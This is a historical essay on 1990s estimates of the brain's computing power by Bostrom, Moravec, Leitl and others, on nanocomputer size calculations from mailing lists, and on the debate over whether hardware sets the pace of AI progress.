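Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, moved the upper date forward from 2024. He expected supercomputers to reach the top of the range before 2019, even with a slower doubling time of two years. The date is earlier because he started from Blue Gene, a computer IBM was still planning, which he expected to perform 10^15 operations per second in about 2005. Reaching 10^17 from there takes 6.6 doublings, which leads to 2018. This time he used the rounded target, and 2.5 × 10^17 would have given 2021.

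### Timing and dendrites

One of Bostrom's caveats concerns the timing of a neuron's inputs. He thought that a simulation with one-millisecond steps would capture the effects of timing, except perhaps in a few special cases such as locating a sound by comparing the two ears. His figure of 100 signals per second corresponded to ten-millisecond steps, so an unoptimised simulation with the shorter steps would need ten times as much computation. He left his estimate unchanged because the other figures in it seemed too high.

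In the note, Bostrom's "ops" changed from bits to the updates of a simulation. The tenfold increase is right for a program that updates every synapse at every step, but too large for the bits in his original multiplication. Recording which of ten one-millisecond slots a signal arrived in takes log2(10), or about 3.3 bits. Adding those to the original five raises the total by two-thirds, to about 4 × 10^17.

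The second caveat is from Bostrom's June 1999 post. He wrote that much of the brain's computing power might lie in interactions between signals in the dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its inputs, and that dendrites might multiply signals as well as add them. Multiplying the number of neurons by the synapses per neuron and the resources each synapse needs treats every signal separately, so the resulting estimate could be too low. This weakened the paper's claim that the true value could not be much higher than 10^17. Bostrom allowed for the same possibility in 2001, when he also gave the result of the synapse count as 10^16 to 10^17 instead of a single figure.

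Later opinions differ about how large the correction should be. Carlsmith reports that the futurist Ray Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per signal in 2005 to cover such interactions, which brought his upper bound to 10^19 calculations per second. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who spent much of his PhD on the idea that dendrites separate real brains from artificial networks, told Open Philanthropy that a handful of artificial neurons could do the work of each biological one. If Zador is right, the correction is no larger than the uncertainty in the firing rate.

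Bostrom considered other mechanisms and dismissed them. He thought that communication between neurons that bypasses synapses was limited. The brain also regulates its levels of chemical messengers, but he judged that these levels hold very little information compared with the pattern of synapses. He found it implausible that quantum effects in microtubules play any part in thought. He gave a more general warning in his December 1997 draft, "We cannot even be 100% sure that the value is within this interval", but left it out of the published version.

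### The postscripts

Bostrom tracked hardware progress in a series of postscripts. In October 1998 he reported that the US Department of Energy had ordered a machine of 10^13 operations per second for 2000, in line with Moore's law or slightly ahead of it. In August 2000, with Blue Gene planned, he thought that hardware was moving somewhat faster than expected. By October 2005 the fastest supercomputer was IBM's Blue Gene/L, at 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second. This was about a quarter of the speed he had expected from Blue Gene, but it exceeded Moravec's estimate for the brain. Growth since December 1997 works out at one doubling every twelve to thirteen months, close to the faster of his two rates. He added that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred.

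In the same postscript, Bostrom reported new support for the lower figure. Researchers had reproduced the early stages of hearing on a computer, and scaling up from their work also gave 10^14. He named no source, but he was probably referring to an estimate by Lloyd Watts that Kurzweil published in 2005. As Carlsmith quotes it, matching a person's ability to locate sounds takes 10^11 calculations per second, and the regions responsible contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so multiplying by 1,000 gives 10^14.

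The agreement is weaker than it looks because Watts's estimate scales by number of neurons and Moravec's by volume. A tenth of a percent of the brain's neurons is about 10^8, the same number as in the retina, but the hearing program needs a hundred times as much computing as the vision program. Scaled by neurons, the two estimates therefore disagree by a factor of 100. Moravec could have replied that he would expect this if larger neurons do more work, and the result does fit his argument for using volume. It fits much less well with Bostrom's description of the method as an average capacity per neuron multiplied by the number of neurons.

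In the 2005 postscript, Bostrom also calculated a figure far above the range, about 2 × 10^19 floating-point operations per second for a whole brain simulated at the level of detail planned for the Blue Brain project. The project, a collaboration between IBM and the Swiss university EPFL, had set out to simulate a small column of cortex with 10,000 neurons in real time, on a computer performing 2.28 × 10^13 floating-point operations per second. The simulation would model the neurons' shapes and the ion channels in their membranes, which was much more detail than Bostrom had assumed.

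That result fits a brain of 10^10 neurons. With the 10^11 he used in the paper, the result would be 2 × 10^20. Blue Brain uses about 2.3 billion operations per second for each neuron, compared with 2.5 million at the top of Bostrom's range and 1,000 at the bottom. Each increase in detail therefore multiplies the requirement by roughly a thousand or more.

Bostrom thought that if Blue Brain succeeded, it would provide "hard evidence of an upper bound" on the computing power that human intelligence needs. He was right that a working simulation would show that a given amount of computing is enough, which a synapse count cannot show. But he scaled up the speed of the computer the project planned to use. That speed would show what the simulation needed only if the simulated column ran on that machine in real time and behaved like the real one.

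In the last postscript, from March 2008, Bostrom put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%, all things considered. His abstract had said the paper would outline "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century. He explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and had not meant to deny that there was a case against. The paper's slowest hardware schedule already extended to 2034, since supercomputers would reach the upper figure in 2024 and AI researchers might wait another ten years to use one.

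## Rival figures and nanocomputer designs on the mailing lists

Bostrom called 10^17 an upper bound, but people on the same mailing lists were posting figures well above and below his range. Eugene Leitl, who had attacked Moravec's extrapolation from the retina, put the brain at 10^20 operations per second. Robert Bradbury put the neocortex, which he thought largely accounts for human intelligence, at as little as 10^11. Several of these writers also wanted the figures to work out how small a thinking machine could be if it were built from the molecular parts that Drexler had designed.

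### Leitl's 10^20

Leitl (1997), in *UPLOAD*, offered his estimate as devil's advocate, in a post about the hardware needed to run a copy of a human brain:

10^11 neurons × 10^4 synapses × 100 operations per millisecond × 1,000 milliseconds = 10^20 operations per second

The result is so high mainly because the computer updates every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a signal has arrived. John K. Clark had objected to this rate in September 1996, pointing out that neurons seldom fire more than 100 times a second and that only 1% to 10% of them are firing at any moment, which implies an average of one to ten spikes per neuron per second. A program that did its 100 operations only when a signal arrived would therefore need 10^17 to 10^18 operations per second. The program would still have to update each neuron every millisecond, because a neuron's voltage drifts between spikes,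 but at 100 operations per update this adds only 10^16 operations per second.

Leitl assumes twice as many synapses as Bostrom, ten times as many events at each synapse, and 20 operations per bit. These assumptions account for a factor of 400 in the thousandfold difference between their estimates, and Bostrom's rounding accounts for the rest.

Leitl answered Clark that nobody knew how the brain codes its signals, so he assumed the worst case. He argued that a hardware designer has to give each channel enough capacity for the fastest signals it might carry. That is sound advice for a single wire, but a processor shared among many synapses only has to keep up with their combined traffic. The brain also could not power the traffic Leitl allowed for. A signal at every synapse every millisecond is 10^18 signals per second, which at Meier's 10^-14 joules each would use 10 kilowatts, 400 times the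 brain's power supply.

For a detailed simulation, though, 10^20 operations per second is not excessive. It amounts to a billion per second for each neuron, and the Blue Brain project later planned for 2.3 billion. Leitl used the same ratio in October 1998, when he wrote that a high-end PC, at about 10^9 operations per second, could not run even one anatomically correct neuron in real time. He also doubted that a cluster of 10,000 such machines, which would reach the 10^13 operations per second given in *Mind Children*, could act intelligently, even if it didn't have to copy a particular brain. He gave no calculation for this second claim, and the 10^20 figure doesn't support it, because that figure is for simulating the synapses one by one.

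In 1996 Leitl described himself as an uploader and a proponent of strong AI. He worried that extravagant promises would cause nanotechnology to lose its funding, as he thought had happened to AI in the 1980s.

### Fifty tons of memory chips

In his post, Leitl also estimated the memory a copy would need. He allowed 50 bits per synapse for its strength, its delay and the identity of the neuron it connects to. With ten thousand synapses, each neuron needs half a million bits. He rounded this up to a million, which gave 10^17 bits for the whole brain. The densest memory chips in laboratories held 10^9 bits, so a copy would need 100 million of them, together weighing 50 tons and drawing 100 megawatts.

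He rated a PC's speed at 10^8 operations per second, the rate at which it could fetch data from main memory. At that speed, one PC would take about 32,000 years to simulate one second of brain activity.

Clark (1997) replied in *UPLOAD* the same day, disputing only the memory estimate. He cited a 1994 report in *Science* which found that long-term potentiation, the strengthening of synapses that neuroscientists think stores memories, spreads to many synapses on different neurons. If so, each synapse does not hold a separate piece of memory. Clark therefore allowed only a thousandth of a bit per synapse, or at most 10^12 bits in all.

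Leitl had answered this argument in 1996. He said he was estimating what a simulation has to compute, not what a person remembers, and that a model with missing synapses might fail to distinguish one person from another. That second concern applies only to copying a particular person. The same message shows how casually people did these sums. Leitl multiplied 60 bits by 10,000 synapses and got 60,000 instead of 600,000. He also apologised for an earlier estimate of a million, although it was nearly right.

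### Bradbury's count of spikes

In December 1999, a list participant remarked that IBM's planned Blue Gene, at 10^15 operations per second, would fall two orders of magnitude short of the brain. Bradbury replied that Moravec's figure was only 10^14 and that the neocortex might need far less. He assumed that each of its 20 billion neurons fires 10 to 100 times a second, which gives roughly 10^11 to 10^12 operations per second.

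Bradbury's figure counts one operation per spike, however many synapses the spike reaches. If each neuron has 5,000 synapses, as Bostrom assumed, the same inputs give 10^15 to 10^16 signals per second. Bradbury thought his figure helped to explain why computers running at far less than a billion operations per second could recognise speech. But speech recognition is only one task, and a program may do it quite differently from the brain, as Deep Blue did with chess. Bradbury also wrote that the brain's strength lies in its many processors and the large amount of communication between them, but his count leaves out the communication.

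### Drexler's processor as a yardstick

In his 1992 technical book *Nanosystems*, Drexler designed a mechanical computer in enough detail for others to use in calculations. As Freitas (1999) describes it in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, rods about a nanometre wide slide across one another, and a knob on one rod either blocks the next or lets it move. Gates made this way can be combined into any logic circuit. The benchmark processor, which nobody had built, has a million of them in a cube 400 nanometres wide. It would use 60 nanowatts to perform 10^9 operations per second, about ten times as many as a 1998 desktop PC.

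Dividing an estimate of the brain's speed by 10^9 gives the number of these processors needed to match it. The table counts every kind of operation as one processor operation and leaves out memory and cooling.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Processors | Width if packed in a cube | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradbury, neocortex only, upper figure | 10^12 | 1,000 | 0.004 mm | 0.06 milliwatts |
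| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | 10,000 | 0.009 mm | 0.6 milliwatts |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | 100,000 | 0.019 mm | 6 milliwatts |
| Bostrom, upper figure | 10^17 | 100 million | 0.19 mm | 6 watts |
| Leitl | 10^20 | 100 billion | 1.9 mm | 6 kilowatts |

Leitl's design for a brain needs 100 million times as many processors as Bradbury's design for a neocortex, but it is still smaller than a peppercorn. Width grows only as the cube root of the number of processors, so if the estimate is a thousand times too low, the machine has to be ten times wider. Power grows in direct proportion to the number of processors, and the six kilowatts of heat from Leitl's design would be hard to remove from such a small volume.

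Robin Hanson made this kind of calculation with figures from *Nanosystems* before the book was published. In *Lillipution Uploads*, a post to sci.nanotech, Hanson (1992) imagined uploads living in tiny human-shaped bodies so that they could keep doing physical work. He listed three estimates of the speed needed to simulate a brain: 10^13 instructions per second from Moravec, 10^12 to 10^16 from Merkle, and 10^18 from an article by Schwartz in the journal *Daedalus*. The dispute over the range therefore began at least six years before Bostrom's paper.

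Hanson left speed and memory as variables instead of choosing between the estimates. He filled half of the miniature skull with memory and half with processors, and derived formulas for the body's height, the speed of its thoughts and the heat it gives off. The memory requirement sets the height, and the speed requirement only affects how fast the upload thinks. With Moravec's figures, the formulas give a body about 3 millimetres tall that thinks 6,400 times as fast as a person. With Schwartz's, which require 100,000 times the speed and 1,000 times the memory, they give a body about 3 centimetres tall that still thinks 64 times as fast. The heat rises from about 6 watts to nearly 6 kilowatts.

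When Hanson returned to the idea in *Extropy* (1994), he assumed 10^15 instructions per second and 10^15 bits of memory. With these figures, his upload would be 7 millimetres tall, move about 260 times as fast as a person and use 16 watts. He wrote that it would glow in air and might prefer to live underwater to keep cool.

Clark's version was simpler. In October 1998 Joe Dees told the Extropians list that the brain was already so complex and miniaturised that shrinking it further would be daunting. Jenkins, another participant, referred Dees to the fifth chapter of *Engines of Creation*, saying that he could not improve on Drexler's case. Clark replied that, taking Moravec's 10^13 calculations per second, one of Drexler's computers could do the work with about half an ounce of matter, mostly carbon, and about 15 watts. In *The Joys Of Flesh*, Clark (1996) had credited nearly the same figures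 to Drexler and admitted that they left out the cooling system.

Clark's allowance is far larger than the *Nanosystems* design requires. Ten thousand of those processors weigh about a billionth of a gram and use less than a milliwatt. His 15 watts would power enough of them for 2.5 × 10^17 operations per second, which is 25,000 times his estimate for the brain and equal to Bostrom's upper figure before he rounded it.

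Other writers compared small machines with the brain to show how little computing the machines would need. *Nanomedicine* and the later *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* allow a cell-repair robot 10^6 to 10^9 operations per second. The later book puts this four to nine orders of magnitude below human-equivalent computing.

### Can rods do the work of neurons?

Leitl objected mainly that these calculations compared the speed of the parts. Clark had noted that sound, which determines the speed of rod logic, travels through diamond at 17,500 metres per second, while nerve signals travel at about 100. He added that the parts would be much smaller than neurons, so signals would travel shorter distances, and thought a simulated brain might run 10^9 times as fast as a real one. Leitl considered 100 times realistic and 1,000 a stretch, and dismissed the millionfold speedup he attributed to nanotechnologists.

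He gave two reasons. Neurons grow new connections and change old ones, which rods fixed in place cannot do. Each neuron also connects to about 10,000 others, and he did not see how 10,000 rods could fit around every node without becoming hopelessly tangled. A practical machine would have to send its signals as messages over shared channels, through many intermediate nodes, and he expected this to make it at least a thousand times slower.

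Clark suggested building all 10,000 connections in advance and varying their strengths from zero upwards. Leitl accepted that this might work, but only with the most advanced form of Drexler's technology. His objection also applies to the table above, because its processor counts do not account for moving data between processors. It weakens the claimed speeds more than the small sizes. Even on Leitl's estimate, a machine slowed 1,000-fold by message traffic can use 1,000 times as many processors and still be only a few centimetres wide, though heat would then be a serious problem.

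### A brain the size of a speck

The most carefully worked calculation on the list came from Raymond Van De Walker, a computer engineer, in June 1999. Van De Walker (1999), in *Volume of Human-Equivalent Intelligence*, was arguing against an even smaller machine. The novelist James Halperin had put a human-equivalent brain into the volume of a blood cell, and Van De Walker had written to him to explain why it would not fit. His reasoning ran as follows:

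- The brain has 10 billion neurons with about 300 synapses each, which makes 3 × 10^12 synapses.
- At one byte per synapse, it needs 3 × 10^12 bytes. Drexler had proposed storing data on a molecular tape, a carbon chain with fluorine or hydrogen atoms attached, at about 2 gigabytes per cubic micrometre. The tape therefore takes up 1,500 cubic micrometres.
- Mechanical nanocomputers run about a million times as fast as neurons, so each can look after a million synapses, and three million of them are enough.
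- Each computer needs 64 kilobytes of working memory. At 20 megabytes per cubic micrometre, this takes up another 9,800 cubic micrometres.

The total is 11,300 cubic micrometres, or a cube about 22 micrometres wide. Storing each synapse's address as well, and then doubling everything for safety, increases the width to only about 33 micrometres.

Van De Walker never stated a speed for the brain, but his design implies 3 × 10^15 operations per second if each of its three million computers performs 10^9, like Drexler's processor. That total is inside Bostrom's range. He treated the processors as taking up no space, which is fair if they are as simple as the 7,000-gate designs he had in mind. At Drexler's 16 cubic nanometres per gate, they would add only about 3% to the volume. His figure for working memory is more optimistic. At the 40 cubic nanometres per bit of the *Nanosystems* design, the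 working memory would be about six times larger and the cube would be 40 micrometres wide.

List members mostly criticized Van De Walker's numbers for the brain. Bostrom corrected the neuron count to 100 billion. Timothy Bates also suspected the original count was ten times too low, but said this wouldn't matter because one byte per synapse was a much bigger mistake. He thought a synapse combines signals over space and time in so many ways that it needs several kilobytes and its own processor. Sandberg agreed that one byte was probably too little, since realistic models can have more than 50 variables, but he expected most of this detail to prove unnecessary. His own estimates of the brain's size were about 100 times higher than Van De Walker's, which would make the cube about a tenth of a millimetre wide.

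Sandberg also explained that the argument about Halperin's blood cell did not depend on any of this, because every correction made the machine bigger and the blood cell was already too small. If the estimate was a million times too low, the machine would be the size of a sugar cube instead of a small grain of salt.

Bostrom asked whether the volume included room for cooling, and it did not. Drexler's processor gives off about a kilowatt per cubic millimetre and is cooled by pumping coolant through branching channels at close to the speed of sound. At the same power density, Van De Walker's speck-sized computer would produce only about 11 milliwatts. Larger machines are harder to cool because heat grows with volume, faster than the surface area that releases it. Bostrom suggested an uncertainty of "a couple of orders of magnitude" in the size, which seems modest given that participants' estimates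 of the memory needed for a single synapse differed by a factor of several thousand.

### When a factor of a thousand matters

Measured in gate operations, Merkle's desktop computer far exceeds a brain on either estimate. At 10^25 gate operations per second, it has the power of 100 billion brains if a brain performs 10^14 operations per second, or 100 million if it performs 10^17. The margin is smaller when the machine is rated in instructions. Drexler's processor has a million gates, so the machine would contain 10 billion such processors and perform 10^19 instructions per second. That equals 100,000 brains by Moravec's 1998 estimate, 100 by Bostrom's upper figure and a tenth of one by Leitl's. Even by Leitl's estimate, one machine could run a brain at a tenth of normal speed, and ten could run it in real time. Each machine's processors would together fit into a cubic millimetre and use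 600 watts.

The choice of brain estimate mattered more to anyone who doubted that molecular computers would arrive soon. Clark argued in 1996, much as Bostrom later did, that a large error in Moravec's figure would hardly change the date of the first AI. But Clark assumed that computing speed grows a thousandfold every 20 years, and at that rate the difference between the 10^13 of *Mind Children* and Leitl's 10^20 amounts to about 47 years.

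Leitl rejected the rate as well as the starting figure. He thought computers had already stopped following the trend, because programs too large for the fast memory on the chip spend their time waiting for data. Reaching human equivalence would take several new technologies in succession, from better chip packaging to molecular circuits, and he saw no way to predict when any of them would come to market.

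## The claim that hardware sets the pace of AI

Clark and Leitl were arguing about when fast enough computers would arrive, but a computer as fast as a brain also needs the right program to be intelligent. To turn an estimate of the brain's computing power into a date for machine intelligence, a forecaster has to assume that the software will be ready at about the same time as the hardware. Moravec worked hardest to defend this assumption. He expected researchers to find the software by trial and error once they had fast machines. Merkle expected to copy it from the brain, and Bostrom hoped that neuroscientists would soon know the few learning rules that produce it.

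### Thirty years at one MIPS

By 1998 researchers had been working on AI for almost half a century, and Moravec judged that their machines had barely matched insects. Many researchers thought that full intelligence was centuries away. Moravec replied that they had worked with the same computing power for thirty of those years. Computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI funding fell and more groups shared it, so researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. The table is based on his account, and its price for the 1970s comes from a passage that Bostrom quoted.

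| Period | Typical computer in AI research | Price | Speed (MIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | just under 1 |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 |
| 1990 | Cheap personal computer | $1,000 | 1 |
| 1994 | – | – | 30 |
| 1998 | – | – | 500 |

After 1990 the computing power available to each program doubled slightly more often than once a year, and the programs improved. Robots that could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s were driving across the country. Programs for reading printed text, which had relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters, began to learn unusual typefaces from examples once computers passed 100 MIPS. In 1996 the program EQP proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for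 five weeks at 50 MIPS, so at 1 MIPS it would have needed nearly five years.

Moravec could treat chess as a rough control group because it never went through the hardware freeze. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity. The programs' ratings rose steadily from a beginner's 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, which Moravec credited to a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore. This is good evidence that hardware helps, but chess is unusually well suited to fast searching, and Stockfish later showed that better software could have replaced most of Deep Blue's hardware. Moravec could fairly have answered that nobody had such software in 1997, and that Stockfish's programmers had much faster machines for testing their ideas.

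Evidence of this kind can't easily show how much hardware contributed, because software improved at the same time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes this point about modern AI, and the same is true of the 1990s, when researchers had both faster machines and another decade of ideas. The paper also notes that some software improvements depend on scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gives large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power but small gains with little. This supports Moravec, because a researcher with a slow machine might try the right method and reject it.

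### A path of small steps

Trial and error works only if a reasonable number of trials can reach the goal. As evidence that they can, Moravec pointed out in 1976 that clever behaviour had evolved several times in animals. The last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates was something like a hydra with a simple net of nerves, yet an octopus can work out how to pull the cork from a container to reach the lobster inside. Crows learn as well as most mammals do, but they use parts of the forebrain that mammals lack.

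He also explained how evolution could have managed this in the time available. The number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts, so finding a large design in one go is hopeless, but building it in stages takes far fewer trials. For a design with thirty yes-or-no choices, testing every combination takes about a billion trials. If the choices fall into three groups of ten that can be settled separately, about 3,000 trials are enough, though the result will probably be less efficient than the best possible design.

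*After Life* (Moravec 1989), an article adapted from *Mind Children*, turned this into a plan for robotics. Researchers would give robots new abilities in roughly the order in which animals acquired them, drawing on the biological solutions where they could. Animals started with small nervous systems, so small computers should be enough for the first steps. By 1998 Moravec was proposing to retrace four hundred million years of vertebrate evolution in four decades. (The 1989 article also confirms that his multiplier of 10,000 was a compromise between the ratio of neurons and the ratio of volumes.)

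In his replies to Hanson, Moravec put the number of "survival experiments" behind human intelligence at no more than 10^18. To run that many in forty years, engineers would have to complete about 800 million every second. His plan therefore depended on foresight and borrowing from biology to eliminate nearly all the experiments, and he had no estimate of how many would remain.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, raised a deeper problem. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, the people on that planet would find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence were easy to evolve. Human existence alone is therefore weak evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. The intelligence of octopuses and crows is better evidence, because people could have existed without those animals, but it does not show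 that the last steps to human intelligence were easy.

Shulman and Bostrom also estimated the computing power needed to rerun evolution. They assumed 10^25 neurons, mostly in insects and other small animals, evolving for a billion years. Simulating this in one year would take 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s by their calculation, depending on the detail of the neuron model, although the inputs they list give 10^34 for the lower end. A century of Moore's law would not provide enough computing power. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would save five orders of magnitude or twenty-five. They still concluded that the evolutionary record should make people more confident that human-level AI is feasible. This is a weaker conclusion than Moravec needed, since he was using evolution to support a date.

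### Copying the brain without understanding it

Merkle proposed a way to get the software even if nobody ever worked out how intelligence operates. In June 1989 Donaldson objected that a figure for the brain's speed means little without the programs and the architecture, meaning how the gates are connected. Merkle agreed that both were necessary and said that people would solve both problems. At worst, they would image a brain with molecular precision, work out what each small part does, as they largely had for the retina, then build a copy of each part and connect the copies in the same way as the originals. The computer would have human abilities, though the "grand pattern" might remain a mystery.

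Merkle thought it more likely that researchers would combine clues from the brain with what they learned from writing intelligent programs. In *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures*, published that November, he explained why he did not want to rely on programming alone. AI seemed no closer to common sense after decades of work, and Minsky had said that success might take 500 years or be just around the corner. Merkle wrote that evolution had taken perhaps 100 million years, so people working a hundred thousand times faster would still need a thousand years.

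Copying a brain is a good answer to the claim that nobody will ever have the software, because a brain is a working example, but it helps much less in predicting when the software will exist. The largest complete wiring diagram in 1989 was that of a nematode worm, with 338 nerve cells by Merkle's count. People had traced it by hand, and no fully automated system had yet succeeded with nerve tissue. A human brain has about 300 million times as many neurons. For the copy to behave like the original, the images also have to show each synapse's strength as well as its location. Researchers could tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones by their appearance, and in some cases could judge their strength. Merkle expected new stains to provide more of this information.

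If AI comes from mapping the brain, progress in microscopy and staining matters as much as progress in computing, and human-equivalent hardware might exist before the map does.

Donaldson returned to the subject in a 1990 article in the magazine *Cryonics* on the computers needed to repair frozen brains. He wrote that recognising objects is trivial for people, but that conventional computers, including Cray supercomputers, had failed at it. He said some computer scientists, including Moravec, had concluded that the machines lacked power. Donaldson replied that "power" takes many forms. In his view, only neural networks, in which many simple units work at once, had come anywhere close to recognising objects in a reasonable time, and it was far from clear that any other kind of computer could.

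Merkle answered in the same issue that one could "bury the problem in excess computational power". He calculated that more efficient logic and cheaper energy would increase the capacity he had already assumed by up to twelve orders of magnitude. He also argued that recognition is easier for a repair machine than for an eye, because all molecules of one type are identical and trees are not. Extra computing power helps if somebody already has a program that does the job too slowly. Donaldson doubted that such a program existed for recognition in general, and extra speed does not provide one.

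### A few learning rules

Bostrom proposed copying less of the brain and having the AI learn as a child does. He argued that this could work if its builders supplied fast hardware, a suitable starting structure, the right learning rules and plenty of input from cameras, microphones and robot limbs. He thought the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules, and that neuroscientists were not far from knowing them. One candidate was Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between cells that are active together. He expected that at least some form of learning from reward would also be necessary.

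The starting structure worried Bostrom more. If each human ability depended on its own complicated inborn circuit, researchers would have to decipher all of them. His evidence against this was the flexibility of the cortex. When experimenters rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex, it became sensitive to visual features. People who lost their sight early in life can use their visual cortex to read Braille. Children often recover from large injuries to the cortex because other areas take over. Moravec's 1998 paper makes a complementary argument from genetics, that the human genome holds a few billion bits, far too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons one by one.

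These facts make it plausible that the brain's design is short, but a short design can still be hard to find, as Bostrom's own discussion of whales illustrates. Whales have a much larger cortex than humans but lack human-level language and abstract thought. He suggested that the difference might be a few simple parameters, or only an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships. If so, a researcher could have ample hardware and nearly the right structure and still build a system that lacks human-level language and abstract thought.

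Bostrom called his date of 2012 for the necessary neuroscience "a wild guess". He supported it by noting that much had happened since 1982, when computational neuroscience hardly existed, and that better instruments were on the way. On this schedule, supercomputers would reach the low end of his range by 2008, before the neuroscience was ready, so hardware would not set the pace in that case.

He was more confident about the past. He adopted Moravec's account of the freeze and wrote that AI "couldn't possibly have succeeded" in the 1970s and 1980s because the hardware was too weak, and that this obstacle was now gone. But the freeze shows only that researchers lacked computing power. They may also have lacked ideas, in which case better hardware alone would not be enough.

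### Whose computer, and what about knowledge?

Hanson asked Moravec which computer was supposed to set the pace of AI. If progress depends on the speed of the median researcher's machine, a funder could speed it up greatly by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it depends on the fastest machine available to anyone in AI, Moravec had to show that this machine had not become faster either from 1960 to 1990.

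Moravec's answer to the second possibility was fairly good. AI researchers had never had the money for a supercomputer, and nearly all existing ones were used to design nuclear weapons or break codes. A few laboratories did receive a Connection Machine, which had thousands of small processors linked in a grid. In 1992 Moravec tried half a dozen ways of running his robot-mapping program on one with 4,096 processors. The program had to keep realigning two separate grids, and communication delays held it to about 40 MIPS, only twice the speed of his desktop workstation. This supports both his claim about the freeze and Donaldson's point that how useful a computer's power is depends on how its parts are connected.

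Later figures suggest that computing power stagnated less for the leading systems than for typical ones. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the total computation used to train 19 milestone systems between 1952 and 2010. It doubled about every 21 months, which over thirty years is a factor of more than 100,000, about as much as Moravec said computers in general had improved. The figures measure total computation, not speed, so longer runs may explain part of the growth. A program that runs for a day instead of a second does 86,400 times as much work. The figures also cover few systems, but they are closer to the maximum that Hanson asked about than Moravec's typical workstations are.

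Hanson also asked about the role of knowledge. Moravec's examples of progress were chess and the recognition of images, speech and handwriting. Hanson wrote that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought computing power was the obstacle there. They had chosen problems where the obstacle seemed to be how much a program knew, and they blamed slow progress on the amount of knowledge that somebody had to encode, which faster machines would not necessarily help with.

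Moravec replied that these researchers had made a "giant mistake" in trying to reproduce intelligence from conscious thought alone. He said most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether progress in acquiring that knowledge was also linked to hardware. Moravec did not answer directly, but wrote that bigger systems would need much more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted, and that he hoped a commercial robot industry would pay for it. If so, the date of AI depends on that industry's growth as well as on the price of computers.

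### A thousand researchers or ten

Moravec used a small model to try to answer Hanson's question about dismissing researchers. In the model, a researcher and a workstation with support each cost $100,000 a year. The workstation runs at 100 MIPS in the first year, and human-level AI needs 10^8 MIPS. The price of computing halves every year, so workstations reach that speed after about twenty doublings, in year 20.

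With fewer researchers, each gets a larger share of the computers and reaches the target sooner. Moravec assumes a fixed computer budget of $100 million a year and does not add the saved salaries to it. The last column of the table multiplies the number of researchers by his number of years.

| Researchers | Computer budget for each | Speed in year 1 (MIPS) | Year of human-level AI | Researcher-years available |
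|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 100 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | $200,000 | 200 | 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | $800,000 | 800 | 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | $10 million | 10,000 | 14 | 140 |

Dismissing 99% of the researchers would bring the hardware forward by only six years and leave less than a hundredth of the labour. Moravec did not believe that ten people could do enough trial and error in fourteen years, because many discoveries depend on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". This is a sensible reason to keep the researchers, but it weakens his original claim. If the number of researchers matters this much, hardware is not the only thing that sets the pace. He had already conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, and claimed only that computing power was the "pacing factor" in the circumstances of the time.

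Hanson replied that the model was incomplete because it left out the number of trials needed, the cost of each, and how the number of trials depends on the number of researchers. He wanted a production function, the economist's term for a formula that would give the rate of successful trials from the computers and people available. Without one, the model does not rule out the absurd conclusion that, if researchers never get in one another's way, the best policy is to stop all research, wait until the hardware is cheap, and then hire millions of people. A million people would complete 20,000 researcher-years of work in about a week.

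Moravec's published replies end there, but economists have since estimated functions of this kind. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used a standard formula for research effort F:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the computing power used for research, L is the researchers' labour, and γ sets the weight of each. σ measures how easily computing power and labour can replace each other. If σ is above 1, more or better researchers can make up for slow computers. If it is below 1, whichever input is scarce holds back the work.

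Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how four AI companies changed their mix of staff and computers between 2014 and 2024 as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their basic version gave 2.58, which means that researchers can easily replace computing power. When they assumed instead that progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate was indistinguishable from zero, which means that researchers can hardly replace computing power. They had only 27 observations and had to guess how much computing went to research, so the data do not settle which result is right. Moravec's claim depends on something like the second result, while McCarthy's confidence in good programming on existing machines fits the first.

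Moravec's four cases all have the same total computing power, so under either value of σ in the formula, dismissing researchers can never speed up the research. The earlier dates come entirely from his assumption that AI arrives when one researcher's machine reaches 10^8 MIPS. His model estimates when a computer could first run a finished mind and assumes that researchers will have finished one by then.

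### The Fifth Generation

Duch was surprised that Moravec emphasized speed so much when Japan had already tried that approach. The Fifth Generation project, which the Japanese trade ministry started in 1982, set out to build computers for logical reasoning and measured their speed in logical inferences per second. Duch wrote that not much had come of it. According to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993), the project ran for ten years, cost 54 billion yen (about $417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers.

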